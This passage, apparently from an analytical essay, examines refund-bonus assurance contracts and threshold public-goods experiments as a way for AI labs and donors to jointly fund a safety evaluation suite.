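With a pool of $3 million or less, three labs can still end up paying for everything while the fourth pays nothing. A larger pool makes the split more even. At $8 million, the only equilibrium is for each lab to pay $3 million, or 60% of its valuation. Economists call this a Lindahl price, which is an individual price based on what each person gains. With a pool of $12 million, the four labs would pledge no more than $10 million between them, so the campaign could not reach its threshold.

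Under the even split, the organizer owes the whole $8 million even if the campaign falls one dollar short, compared with at most $0.6 million under Tabarrok's fixed bonus. With only four labs and known valuations, the fixed bonus looks like the better choice.

### Waiting for the deadline

Zubrickas's analysis assumes that everyone pledges at the same time, but crowdfunding sites usually show a running total. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* that a proportional bonus is the same for an early pledge as for a late one, so contributors do better to wait and see whether others will cover the cost. Everyone then rushes to pledge at the deadline, which they call a race condition. If the pledges fall short, there is no time to make up the difference.

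One solution is to pay more for early pledges. In Chandra and colleagues' system, each pledge buys securities that pay out if the campaign fails, and a given sum buys fewer of them over time. Damle and colleagues considered this too hard to explain to ordinary contributors and too costly to run on a blockchain. They proposed simpler formulas that add a premium for early pledges. In one, the premium shrinks by a constant ratio with each new contributor, and in another it shrinks with time. They proved that if the bonus rises with the size of the pledge and falls with delay, people pledge as soon as they arrive and the total reaches the threshold in equilibrium.

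Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, suggest an even simpler rule, under which only pledges in the first half of the campaign earn a bonus. In their model, an early pledge brings the total closer to the threshold but gives the person who made it less reason to add more, and these effects cancel out. They argue that early pledges still matter because they signal that people intend to cooperate, and that others respond in kind.

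Four labs would not need any of these formulas. They could hand sealed pledges to the organizer, who would open them all at once.

### Pledging only for the bonus

A common objection is that a refund bonus will attract people who don't care about the good being funded. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* predicts that such people will be upset when they have to pay, or may even sabotage the campaign to avoid paying.

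In Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok answers that people will keep signing up for the bonus until someone pushes the total over the threshold, and then the bonus seekers have to pay like everyone else. In the four-lab contract, someone with no use for the suite would risk $3 million to win $0.2 million, which is a good bet only if the contract has more than about a 94% chance of failing.

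This answer depends on whether the organizer can collect pledges. A bonus seeker who cannot or will not pay $3 million risks much less, so the organizer needs a deposit or an enforceable contract. The organizer can also exclude strangers by limiting the offer to named labs.

Labs that do want the suite could still agree to make the campaign fail. Three would pledge, one would refuse, and the four would share $0.6 million in bonuses. But they would give up $8 million in gains from the suite, so they would profit only if each bonus exceeded about $2.7 million. Cason and colleagues keep the bonus below what a contributor gains from success, so that pledging just to collect it cannot be an equilibrium.

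### A lab that would rather not have the suite

Suppose instead that one lab doesn't want the suite because it would help the lab's rivals more than the lab itself, perhaps by exposing a weakness in its models. The lab might save $5 million on its own testing but lose $6 million in sales, so its valuation would be minus $1 million. If the other three pledged, it would lose $4 million by joining them and nothing by refusing, so it would refuse, and the organizer would owe the others $0.6 million. Yet the suite would be worth $14 million to the four labs together, $2 million more than it costs.

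The organizer could leave this lab out and ask the other three for $4 million each, on the condition that all three pledge. Pledging would again be a dominant strategy for them. If the reluctant lab had a small positive valuation instead, say $2 million, the organizer could charge it $1 million and the others about $3.7 million each. Both solutions require the organizer to know the valuations, because otherwise any lab can claim to dislike the suite and then use it for free.

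*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2019) gives opponents of a project their own campaign. In its example, some residents want a garbage dump and others want it built elsewhere. People can pledge for or against the dump. Each side has its own target, and the first side to reach its target wins. The losing side gets refunds and a share of a bonus pool. If each side values its preferred result at more than its target and the pool is not too large, people pledge for the result they prefer.

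A campaign against an evaluation suite would be less effective than one against a dump, because opponents who won could stop the organizer's project but not prevent the other labs from paying for a similar suite outside the contract.

### A patron who might step in

The bonus makes pledging dominant only if the suite will not be built when the campaign fails. Suppose a foundation is certain to pay the $12 million if the labs do not. No lab is then pivotal, because the labs get the suite either way. A lab that expects the other three to pledge gains $5 million by refusing and only $2 million by pledging, so it refuses.

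A lab may refuse to pledge even if the rescue isn't certain. If there is a 40% chance of rescue, refusing is worth $2 million on average, the same as pledging. If the chance is any higher, the refund bonus leaves the organizer worse off. In equilibrium, exactly one lab refuses, and the organizer pays the three that pledged a total of $0.6 million in bonuses. The foundation may then pay $12 million for a suite that the labs would have bought themselves.

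There is some experimental evidence for this effect. In *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* (2015), participants could pledge toward a shared good, with a full refund if total pledges fell short. In some sessions, compulsory taxes then paid for the good anyway. Participants were less willing to contribute voluntarily in those sessions, even though they would be taxed if the pledges fell short.

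AI labs have good reason to expect a rescue. The British government already pays for work on Inspect Evals, and Coefficient Giving could easily afford the $12 million suite. A patron could announce that it will not step in, but the labs know that a patron that wants the suite will be tempted to pay for it if the contract fails.

The patron would be more effective if it committed part of the money beforehand, on condition that the campaign succeeds. If it contributed $4 million, each lab would pay $2 million and gain $3 million. A lab would then refuse only if it thought the chance of a rescue was above 60%. The patron could also back the refund bonus.

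A second campaign without the labs that refused would weaken the contract in the same way as a rescue, so the organizer has to convince the labs beforehand that there will be no second campaign.

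## Theory when valuations are private and contributors are many

The four-lab calculations assumed that each lab knew what the suite was worth to the others. But a lab knows only its own valuation and has to guess at the rest, and an organizer who asks may not get an honest answer. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that people gain by pretending to want a public good less than they do. He concluded that no decentralized price system could supply such goods at the right level. Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that conclusion. When valuations are private, the challenge is much weaker for large groups than for small ones.

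### Who pledges, and why

In the later part of his 1998 paper, Tabarrok assumes that each person's valuation is drawn at random, independently of everyone else's. Everyone knows the distribution, but each person learns only their own valuation. The contract is the same as before, with a threshold of K pledges, a price of S and a refund bonus of F.

The effect of one more pledge depends on how many other people pledge:

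- If K or more others pledge, the group gets the good anyway, and pledging costs S.
- If exactly K − 1 others pledge, the person is pivotal. Pledging brings a good worth V at a price of S.
- If fewer than K − 1 others pledge, the campaign fails either way, and pledging earns F.

A person's valuation affects the decision only when they are pivotal. Otherwise, someone who badly wants the good and someone who has no use for it gain or lose the same amount by pledging. Each person therefore pledges if their valuation is at or above some cut-off, V*. For a person exactly at the cut-off, the benefit of possibly being pivotal equals the expected payment:

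V* × (chance of being pivotal) = S × (chance of success) − F × (chance of failure)

The right-hand side is also what the organizer can expect to collect from each pledger after paying bonuses. Adding this up over the expected number of pledgers gives Tabarrok's formula:

Expected revenue net of bonuses = V* × K × (chance that exactly K people pledge)

When exactly K people pledge, each of them has to pay to get the good, just as they would for a private good. Tabarrok explains that all of the organizer's expected profit comes from the chance that exactly K people pledge.

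### The square-root rule

Suppose valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the good costs nothing to produce. Tabarrok finds that the best contract for a large group requires about half the people to pledge and has a cut-off of about 50 cents. It succeeds about half the time.

He also writes, mistakenly, that expected profit is proportional to N/2. That would require the chance that exactly half the group pledges to stay the same as the group grows, but it falls, just like the chance of getting exactly half heads in a series of coin tosses. That chance is 38% for 4 tosses, 8% for 100 and 0.8% for 10,000. For large groups, it is about 0.8/√N. Multiplying this by a cut-off of 0.5 and a threshold of N/2 gives expected revenue of about 0.2√N.

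| People | Expected total value of the good | Most the contract can be expected to raise | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2 | $0.41 | 21% |
| 100 | $50 | $2 | 4% |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $20 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $200 | 0.04% |

A larger group still raises more in total, as Tabarrok proved, but 100 times as many people raise only about ten times as much money. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) derives the same square-root growth for a more general class of funding mechanisms.

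### What the bonus adds

In this model, the bonus and the price affect expected revenue only through the cut-off. An organizer could therefore drop the bonus, lower the price until the cut-off is back where it was, and expect the same revenue. So the best contract with a bonus earns no more than the best contract without one.

The bonus still helps people coordinate because it rules out the equilibrium in which nobody pledges. Tabarrok shows that in a large group, only one equilibrium remains.

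### A floor under valuations

The square-root rule depends on the possibility that some people don't value the good at all. Suppose instead that everyone knows valuations are spread evenly between 20 cents and $1. The organizer can ask each person for just under 20 cents, require everyone to pledge, and offer a tiny bonus. Pledging is then a dominant strategy, as it was when valuations were known. A group of 10,000 would pay nearly $2,000 for a good worth $6,000 to them. The organizer only needs to know that nobody values the good at less than 20 cents.

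This does not work if there are exceptions. If one person in 1,000 has no use for the good, the chance that a group of 10,000 contains no such person is about 1 in 22,000. For a group of four, it is 99.6%.

A contract can work for a moderately sized group if almost everyone's valuation is above some floor. In another of Tabarrok's examples, the valuations of 100 people follow a bell curve centered on 50 cents. The best contract requires all 100 to pledge and has a cut-off of about 24 cents. These figures fit a standard deviation of about 8 cents, at which the contract succeeds about 90% of the time (Tabarrok says over 99%) and raises an average of about $22. When valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $1, 100 people raise only $2.

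### Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem

A better-designed contract would not avoid the problem. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups in which everyone must agree to a project and each person's valuation is private and independent of the others'. They proved that as the group grows, the probability that it agrees to a worthwhile project falls toward zero. This can happen even if everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

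*Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) extends the result to goods that a group can buy in any quantity. If the lowest possible valuation is below the cost per person, the amount provided tends to zero. This is because people with high valuations can pretend to have low ones, so an organizer has to let them keep some of the benefit. Norman's analysis also implies a limit on what any voluntary scheme can raise. For valuations spread evenly between $0 and $1, the limit is about 0.23√N, so Tabarrok's contract, at 0.2√N, is close to the best possible.

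The theorem requires independent valuations, voluntary participation, a balanced budget and a good that is open to everyone. The cost must also rise in proportion to the size of the group. Several of these conditions may not hold for safety tools.

The clearest exception is a project with a fixed cost, such as an evaluation suite, which costs the same to build whether 100 people use it or 10,000. Norman explains that in a group of N people, the contribution needed from each then falls in proportion to 1/N, while the chance of being pivotal falls only in proportion to 1/√N, so a large enough group can pay.

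But the group may have to be very large. Suppose an organizer needs $50,000, as Arcadia did for Inspect Evals, and valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The contract would need about 1.6 million potential contributors to have a 50% chance of success and cover its costs on average. About half of them would pledge roughly six cents each, for a suite worth nearly $80 million to the whole group.

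The labs' valuations may also be correlated. A new law requiring safety tests, for example, would make every lab want the suite more. Theorists have designed contracts that exploit such correlations by tying each participant's payment to what the others report. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) says these contracts can often get people to take part voluntarily while balancing the budget on average. But they tend to be fragile, because the organizer must know what participants believe about one another, which Hellwig considers highly implausible. A correlation would be more useful if it convinced the organizer that every lab's valuation was above some floor.

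If an outside funder covers the deficit, the budget no longer has to balance. Hellwig shows that a voluntary scheme can then produce the good whenever its value exceeds its cost. Philanthropists already pay for many safety tools, so the balanced-budget requirement is easy to relax. The contract would then reduce the need for patronage but not replace it.

Donors may also be altruists. In the group of 10,000, a self-interested person at the 50-cent cut-off pays less than half a cent on average, because their chance of being pivotal is only 0.8%. Someone who also counted other people's benefits, at 1% of their value, would gain about $50 from the good and be willing to pay 40 cents for the same chance of being pivotal. A little altruism can therefore matter more than the design of the contract, especially for a tool that benefits many people.

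Tabarrok's result also depends on the good's value jumping at a single level of funding, as *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) objects. If the value rises smoothly instead, the paper argues, people may give far too little. An organizer can create a jump by promising to build nothing below the threshold. But if a campaign for 200 evaluations raised enough money for 190, the organizer would have to refund it all to keep that promise, and contributors might doubt that the organizer would do so.

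### Shutting out people who do not pay

The square-root rule does not apply when the organizer can exclude non-payers. Norman's scheme charges a fixed fee and provides the good only if the fees cover the cost, so it is an assurance contract for a club good. People who value the good at more than the fee do best by paying, whatever the others do. If valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $1, half of a group of 10,000 would pay a 50-cent fee. That would raise about $2,500, compared with $20 if the good were open to all.

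Norman proves that in a large group, no voluntary scheme does much better than a fixed fee. The group will almost certainly get the good if some fee can raise more per person than the good costs. But the fee excludes some people, even though sharing the good with them would cost nothing. A 50-cent fee excludes half the group. A nonprofit can charge less than a profit-maximizing company. If the good costs 16 cents per person, a 20-cent fee covers the cost and excludes only a fifth of the group.

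Norman also points out that after collecting the fees, a well-meaning organizer has every reason to let everyone use the good. If people expect this, they have little reason to pay. An organizer who wants to build open infrastructure would find it especially hard to convince them that people who don't pay will be excluded.

### When large groups succeed

In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study a similar problem in which the benefit is known but each person's cost of taking part is private. Everyone in a group of n people gains if at least m take part. As the group grows, success becomes almost certain if m grows more slowly than n to the power of 2/3, and failure becomes almost certain if m grows faster. At exactly this rate, a requirement of 100 people in a group of 1,000 would rise to 10,000 in a group of 1 million.

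The reason is again the chance of being pivotal, which is about 1/√m at most. People take part only if their cost is less than the benefit multiplied by that chance, so if costs are spread evenly, the share willing to take part is roughly proportional to 1/√m. The group needs a share of m/n. As the group grows, enough people will be willing only if m/n falls faster than 1/√m, which happens when m grows more slowly than n^(2/3).

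Battaglini and Palfrey then add an organizer who asks for volunteers. If fewer than m come forward, nobody has to do anything. If m or more do, the organizer picks m of them at random. This is close to an assurance contract, with the extra promise that nobody will contribute unnecessarily. It does not change the limit for very large groups, but it can help a great deal in groups of realistic size. In one example, a group of 10,000 that needs about 500 participants succeeds more than 20% of the time with the organizer. Under the same assumptions, no group of 200 or more has any chance without one.

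Letting people wait to see how many others join does not change the limit either. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), people can join at any time but get no refund if the effort fails. Early participation encourages others to join, but a slow start can make people so pessimistic that they stop joining. In very large groups, the effort either succeeds immediately or fails.

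These results are fairly encouraging for a tool with a fixed cost. A campaign that needs 1,000 pledges of $50 still needs only 1,000 if its audience grows from 10,000 people to 100,000. But the larger audience helps only if it contains more people who hardly mind paying $50.

### Four labs or thousands of donors

With four labs, the contract's success depends heavily on what the organizer knows about the lowest valuation. Suppose each lab's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 million. The average is still $5 million, and there is a 91% chance that the $12 million suite is worth building. If the organizer asks each lab for $3 million and requires all four to pledge, each lab has a 70% chance of valuing the suite at more than the price, but the chance that all four do is only 24%.

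The organizer could instead go ahead if at least three labs pledge, and split the cost equally among those that do. A lab would then pledge only if it valued the suite at $5 million or more, because it might be able to free ride. The chance of success would rise to just 31%.

If all four labs had to contribute, a refund bonus of $0.2 million would raise the chance of success from 24% to about 29% and cost its backer $0.36 million on average. The backer could get the same result at the same average cost by instead promising about $1.25 million toward the suite if the campaign succeeded. A larger conditional gift of $4 million would cut the price to $2 million per lab and raise the chance of success to 41%.

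The contract does much better if the organizer can find labs that are very likely to value the suite at more than $3 million. If each of the four labs has a 95% chance of valuing it that highly, all four will pledge at least 81% of the time. The organizer could talk to the labs first and leave out any that seemed doubtful, although the remaining labs would then have to pay more.

An organizer cannot realistically require thousands of donors to all pledge. Suppose a campaign needs $20 from at least 5,000 of 10,000 researchers, and each is as likely to pledge as not. The campaign will succeed about half the time, but a researcher who pledges has only a 0.8% chance that their pledge will decide the outcome. A self-interested researcher would pledge only if the suite were worth at least about $1,270 to them, more than 60 times the price.

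## Laboratory experiments on threshold funding

Economists test these predictions with a threshold game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much of it to put toward a shared good. If the contributions reach the threshold, every member, including those who gave nothing, gets a cash payment that represents the good's value. If they fall short, nobody gets the payment, and whether contributors get their money back depends on the experiment's rules. The experimenter sets the payments and so knows exactly what the good is worth to each person, which nobody knows in a real campaign.

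Schmidtz published an early experiment on threshold funding in 1989 with the economists Mark Isaac and James Walker. In such experiments, some groups reach the threshold repeatedly, while others under the same rules end up contributing nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so theory alone does not predict which groups will succeed.

In Bagnoli and McKee's *Voluntary Contribution Games* (1991), participants knew the threshold, everyone's income and how much each person valued the good, and they got their money back if the group fell short. The results supported the prediction that such groups will pay for a good worth more than it costs. Later experiments were less favorable. *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games* (Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2021) puts the usual success rate at 30% to 70% when people can contribute any amount.

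The step return is the ratio of a good's value to its cost. In experiments with low, medium and high step returns, people contributed more as the step return rose. Groups with higher step returns also tend to reach the threshold more often, but results vary widely even among groups with the same step return.

### Why groups fall just short

Alberti and colleagues looked for the reason in data from 290 participants at the University of Kent, who played in groups of five for 25 rounds. In the standard version, each person had 55 units of money, the threshold was 125, and the good was worth 50 to each of them. The good was worth 250 to the group, twice its cost, and an equal share of the cost was 25.

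In the first round, the most common contribution was exactly an equal share. This seems fair but leaves no margin for error. If contributions scatter evenly around that amount, the total will fall short about half the time.

Experience did not fix the problem. In groups with a refund, a member who could have profited by covering the shortfall gave more in the next round 51% of the time and less 10% of the time. But after a group raised too much, members who could have given less cut their contributions 38% of the time and raised them 12% of the time. So groups tended to move back above the threshold after falling short and back below it after raising too much. Even when a group hit the threshold exactly, each contributor changed their contribution 27% of the time. If five people decide independently at that rate, the chance that all of them repeat their contributions is about one in five.

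Alberti and colleagues simulated groups that make these small corrections and got success rates of 57% to 59% with a refund. The real groups succeeded 55% to 65% of the time. Many failures may therefore have happened because people tried to pay just enough and guessed wrong, with free riding and fear playing little part.

An organizer can avoid some of this guesswork by naming a fixed price, as in Tabarrok's contract. The organizer can also encourage people to pledge too much and then return the surplus. Gerstmeier, Özcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) tested this approach in *Rebate rules in reward-based crowdfunding*, with groups of ten and a threshold of 300.

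Suppose the four labs pledge $5 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2 million, a total of $14 million for the $12 million suite. A proportional rebate would return one-seventh of each pledge. The other rule that Gerstmeier and colleagues tested caps the largest payments. With a cap of $3.5 million, the first two labs would pay $3.5 million each, and the other two would pay what they pledged.

| What happens to the surplus | Average pledge (equal share is 30) | Campaigns that succeeded |
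|---|---|---|
| The project's creator keeps it | 28 | 35% |
| Backers get it back in proportion | 36 | 88% |
| A cap limits the largest payments | 34 | 85% |

These are large improvements, and unlike a refund bonus, a rebate needs no outside money. But the experiment had only four groups for each rule. The good was also partly excludable, because backers who pledged less than 15 got no reward. Ten pledges of 15 would have covered half the cost, so only the other half depended on people giving more than the reward required.

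### When a refund matters

In some experiments, a refund made little difference. Alberti and colleagues set a threshold of 125 for every group and varied only how much money each person had and whether contributors got a refund.

| Money per person | Success with a refund | Success without a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65% | 61% |
| 55 | 55% | 50% |
| 30 | 61% | 16% |

When each person had 55 or 70 units, groups reached the threshold about as often without a refund as with one. When each had 30 units, groups rarely reached it without a refund. Four people giving everything would have raised only 120 units, which was below the threshold, so all five had to contribute, and each had to risk most of their money without knowing whether the other four would give enough.

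*The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games* (Cartwright and Stepanova, 2015) concluded that a refund helps only if a group has little money compared with the threshold. Without a refund, many such groups tend toward contributing nothing over time. Experiments have found no benefit from a refund when the group's total money was more than twice the threshold, and a clear benefit when it was less than 1.3 times the threshold. In simulations by Alberti and colleagues, the dividing line was about 1.6 times the threshold.

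The leading AI labs are far above that line. Any of them could lose $3 million on a failed evaluation suite without much harm, so the promise of a refund would probably not change their decisions. It might matter more to a group of universities that had to commit most of their spare research money. But a manager at an AI lab who has to justify a failed project may value a refund more than the lab's finances suggest, whereas participants in these experiments could not lose their jobs for wasting the money.

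Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, found that groups did better when members contributed one after another than when they all contributed at once. A full refund improved the results when everyone contributed at once.

Most threshold experiments use a good that is worthless below the threshold, but half an evaluation suite would still be useful. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, studied a good of this kind. Every contribution produced some benefit, and the group got an additional benefit if it reached a threshold. Almost all groups reached it. People gave only slightly more on average when refunds were automatic than when they were unavailable.

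Jacobson and Spraggon also tried optional refunds, which contributors could request after the group fell short, but these worked relatively poorly. An organizer who raised enough for 150 of 200 planned evaluations might want to ask each contributor whether to return the money or spend it on a smaller suite. The experiment suggests that the organizer should decide between these options before collecting pledges.

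### Adding a bonus to the refund

In 2017, Cason and Zubrickas published the first experiment on refund bonuses. They varied the bonus size, the group size and what participants knew about one another's valuations. Participants pledged without seeing a running total, and they responded to the bonus largely as theory predicts. Their departures from the theory fit quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make costlier mistakes less often.

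In a second experiment, published in 2019, Cason and Zubrickas let people pledge over a period and varied the number of projects that needed money. Cason and colleagues then ran the 2021 experiment, which tested a bonus for early pledges only, with groups of ten students at Purdue University. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars, and each student privately valued it at between 20 and 100. The average group valued a project at 600, twice its cost, and no group valued one at less than 469.

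Each campaign lasted two minutes. Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge, and everyone could see the individual pledges and the running total. If a campaign failed, students got their money back. Under two of the three main rules, they also got a 20% bonus, which one rule paid on all pledges and the other only on those from the first minute.

| Result | No bonus | 20% bonus on all pledges | 20% bonus on early pledges |
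|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall when a campaign failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average total after one minute | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Campaigns with a pivotal moment | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time of that moment | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus cost per campaign | None | 21 | 13 |

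Both bonuses clearly raised the success rate. The experiment shows that the early bonus costs less, but not that it leads to more successes, because the difference in success rates between the two bonuses was not statistically significant.

The pivotal moment in the table is the first point at which at least one student would have gained by covering the whole remaining gap. Before that point, at least two people need to give more. Afterward, one person could close the gap, but several may wait for someone else to do it.

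More than a third of campaigns without a bonus never reached a pivotal moment. Students who saw few early pledges from others were less likely to pledge later. In failed campaigns, 22% of students gave nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8% with either bonus.

The bonus on all pledges brought nearly every campaign close to its threshold, but often with only ten seconds left. About 65% of the campaigns that got that close succeeded, roughly the same share as among those that got that close without a bonus. Students may have hurried less because they would earn a bonus if the campaign failed.

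With the early bonus, slightly fewer campaigns reached a pivotal moment, but about 75% of those succeeded. Typically, the group still had a minute left. Success was about 8% more likely for every ten seconds earlier the pivotal moment came. Students also kept pledging in the second minute, when they could no longer earn a bonus.

Eight of the 13 groups with the bonus on all pledges came from the 2019 experiment, so the two studies are not separate confirmations of that rule. The 2021 study added the early bonus.

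### How large the bonus must be

In theory, a refund bonus can be tiny as long as it exceeds the cost of pledging. Cason and colleagues also tested smaller and simpler bonuses, each with four groups of students.

| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| 10% of early pledges | 49% |
| 3 to anyone who pledged at least 30 | 50% |
| 6 to anyone who pledged at least 30 | 63% |
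| 6 to the first five who pledged at least 30 | 48% |
| 6 to the first five who pledged at least 50 | 56% |

An equal share of the cost was 30, so a bonus of 3 was about 10% of a typical pledge and a bonus of 6 was about 20%. The smaller bonuses added only five or six percentage points to the success rate. Only two of these five rules raised it significantly: the bonus of 6 for everyone who pledged at least 30, and the bonus for the first five who pledged at least 50.

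In the four-lab contract, a bonus of $0.2 million would be less than 7% of each lab's $3 million pledge. If labs behaved like the students, that bonus would probably be too small. But the students could pledge any amount, and a campaign could succeed without some of them. None of the rules reproduced Tabarrok's contract, which succeeds only if everyone pledges a fixed amount, making pledging a dominant strategy. A small bonus might work better under that contract because contributors would have less to figure out.

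### Whether the bonus pays for itself

Cason and colleagues argue that an organizer can recover the cost of bonuses by setting the threshold above the cost of the project. The organizer keeps the difference when a campaign succeeds and pays bonuses when it fails. They calculated the organizer's average profit per campaign if the project had cost 273 or 250 while the threshold stayed at 300.

| Real cost of the project | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
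|---|---|---|---|
| 273 (10% markup) | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| 250 (20% markup) | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

The bonus on all pledges reduced the organizer's profit at both markups. The early bonus raised profit, but at a 10% markup the gain was only 1.0, less than the standard error of either figure. At a 20% markup the gain was 6.4, still not much larger than the uncertainty. The experiment shows that the early bonus can roughly pay for itself at these markups, but provides only weak evidence that it increases profit.

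A nonprofit that charged only the project's cost would have no markup to pay for bonuses, so a donor would have to cover them. The early bonus raised the success rate by 23.5 percentage points and would cost the donor an average of about 13 per campaign. That is about 55 per additional successful project, or 18% of the project's cost. The bonus on all pledges would cost about 127 per additional success.

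At the same rates, a donor would spend about $2.2 million on early bonuses for each additional $12 million suite. That is much less than the price of the suite, although the donor could lose up to $2.4 million on a single failed campaign. Four AI labs are unlikely to respond exactly as ten students did, but the comparison shows why a donor might find a bonus attractive even if it never paid for itself.

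The bonuses also affected who paid. As theory predicts, the students' net gains were significantly more equal with the bonus on all pledges than with no bonus.

### When a bonus is a sign of quality

In all of these experiments, participants knew what a successful project would be worth to them. But a lab that pledges toward an evaluation suite cannot be sure that the organizer will produce good tests. In a 2025 paper in *Management Science*, Cason and colleagues tested whether offering a bonus can help with this uncertainty. An organizer who thinks a project is good should expect it to attract support, and so expect to pay fewer bonuses.

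In their experiment, 168 Purdue students acted as entrepreneurs or investors and switched roles during the session. Each project needed $1 from both of two investors. If both backed a good project, each earned a return of $3, and if both backed a bad one, each lost the dollar. An investor who stayed out earned a safe $1.50. About 43% of projects were good. The entrepreneurs knew which ones, but the investors had a one-in-four chance of learning that a bad project was bad.

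In some sessions, an entrepreneur could offer $1 to an investor who backed a project alone. In others, a computer assigned the same bonus at random. Comparing the two separates the effect of what investors infer from the entrepreneur's choice from the effect of the money itself.

| Result | Entrepreneur chose whether to offer a bonus | Computer assigned bonuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that got funding | 45.9% | 17.5% |
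| Bad projects that got funding | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Investors who backed a project with a bonus | 79% | 59% |
| Investors who backed a project without one | 23% | 25% |

The investor figures exclude anyone who had learned that the project was bad. According to the fuller account by Cason and colleagues, entrepreneurs offered a bonus on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. These rates imply that about 63% of the projects on which entrepreneurs chose to offer a bonus were good, compared with a quarter of those without one. When entrepreneurs chose whether to offer a bonus, about 73% of funded projects were good, compared with about half when the computer chose.

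Offering a refund bonus was a useful but far from perfect signal of a project's quality. Bad projects still got funding 31% of the time when their entrepreneurs chose to offer a bonus. Some entrepreneurs with good projects did not offer one, although those who did earned an average of $2.39 per round, compared with $1.65 for those who did not. Cason and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity may be the main reason organizers rarely offer refund bonuses, but they acknowledge that academics may be overlooking practical obstacles.

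These projects were private investments, so investors who stayed out got nothing from a successful project and could not free ride. The experiment also made entrepreneurs pay bonuses from their own money. If a foundation backed the bonus for a nonprofit's evaluation suite, the nonprofit would risk nothing by offering it, and labs would learn little about what the nonprofit thought of its own work. They might learn something from the foundation's willingness to risk the money, if the foundation had examined the project carefully. If a platform required every campaign to offer the same bonus, labs could learn nothing about a project from its bonus.

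### Several projects and the same donors

A campaign to fund an evaluation suite may have to compete with campaigns for a reference model or a red-team dataset. Having several campaigns makes coordination harder, because donors have to guess which project others will choose as well as how much they will give. The risk is greatest without refunds, since donors can lose money by backing a worthwhile project that too few others choose. A donor with a limited budget then has a reason to hold back even if every project is good.

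According to Gerstmeier and colleagues, one way to help backers coordinate is to highlight particular projects. A respected funder could do this for safety tools by naming one campaign as the first priority. This would help even if several projects were equally good, because donors would know which one to consider first.

In the 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues, students always had two projects to choose from, and both could succeed. The other project's value and bonus usually had no significant effect on whether a project succeeded. But students were 35 percentage points more likely to make their first pledge to a project if it had the early bonus than if it had no bonus. An organizer might therefore use an early bonus to draw attention away from other campaigns, which would help that organizer without necessarily helping the field.

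The experiment did not include a condition with only one project, so it cannot show how much the second project hurt the first. It also tested only two projects, and donors who face dozens of campaigns for safety tools would have a much harder time predicting which ones other people will support.

### From students to AI labs

The sums in the 2021 experiment were small. Cason and colleagues paid students one US dollar for every 50 experimental dollars, so a project cost $6, an equal share was 60 cents, and the 20% bonus on that share was 12 cents. Students earned about $26 for the whole session. If people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more money, as in the quantal response model, larger sums might bring results closer to the theory. That would favor contracts in which pledging is a dominant strategy, but not necessarily contracts that work because people are generous or careless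 with small amounts.

As the students gained experience, their success rate fell under all the rules, by about nine percentage points for every ten rounds of two simultaneous campaigns. This was partly because they increasingly waited until the last few seconds to pledge. AI labs might delay even more strategically, since they have lawyers and budget officers. Collecting sealed pledges would avoid a last-second race, but people would no longer be encouraged by seeing others pledge early.

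The project's value may matter more than any of these details. After allowing for the bonus and other differences, Cason and colleagues found that each additional 100 in a project's value to the group raised its chance of success by roughly 30 percentage points. The average project was worth 600, twice its cost. The four-lab suite is worth only 1.67 times its cost, equivalent to a project worth 500 in the experiment. By this estimate, its chance of success would be about 30 points below average, or under 40% even with the early bonus. An organizer might gain more by finding a cheaper way to build the suite than by refining the bonus.

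All the projects in that experiment were also worth more than they cost, and students could work out that this was very likely. An organizer raising money for a safety tool will not know for certain that the tool is worth its cost. Some campaigns for such tools ought to fail, and a bonus that pushed them over the threshold would waste the contributors' money.

The theory of private valuations predicts that large groups will do much worse than small ones. Cason and colleagues cite other research in which groups of 10 found it about as hard to cooperate as groups of 40 or 100. This is mildly encouraging for campaigns with many donors, but some would need thousands, far more than 100.

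Differences in size may be a bigger problem when there are only a few contributors. The students' valuations varied by as much as five to one, but even the highest was only a third of the cost, so nobody could profit by paying for a project alone. A large AI lab might value an evaluation suite at more than $12 million. A smaller lab could then wait from the start for the large one to pay, as students waited for each other in the last seconds of a campaign.

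An organizer could ask the large lab for a bigger share, but the lab might refuse because it considers that unfair. In experiments where some people could contribute at lower cost than others, the low-cost members objected to contributing more, even when this would have made the group better off. Unlike these participants, who were deciding for themselves, a lab's representative would also have to defend an unequal share to colleagues, and perhaps explain why the company was subsidizing a competitor.

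## Crowdfunding data and field experiments

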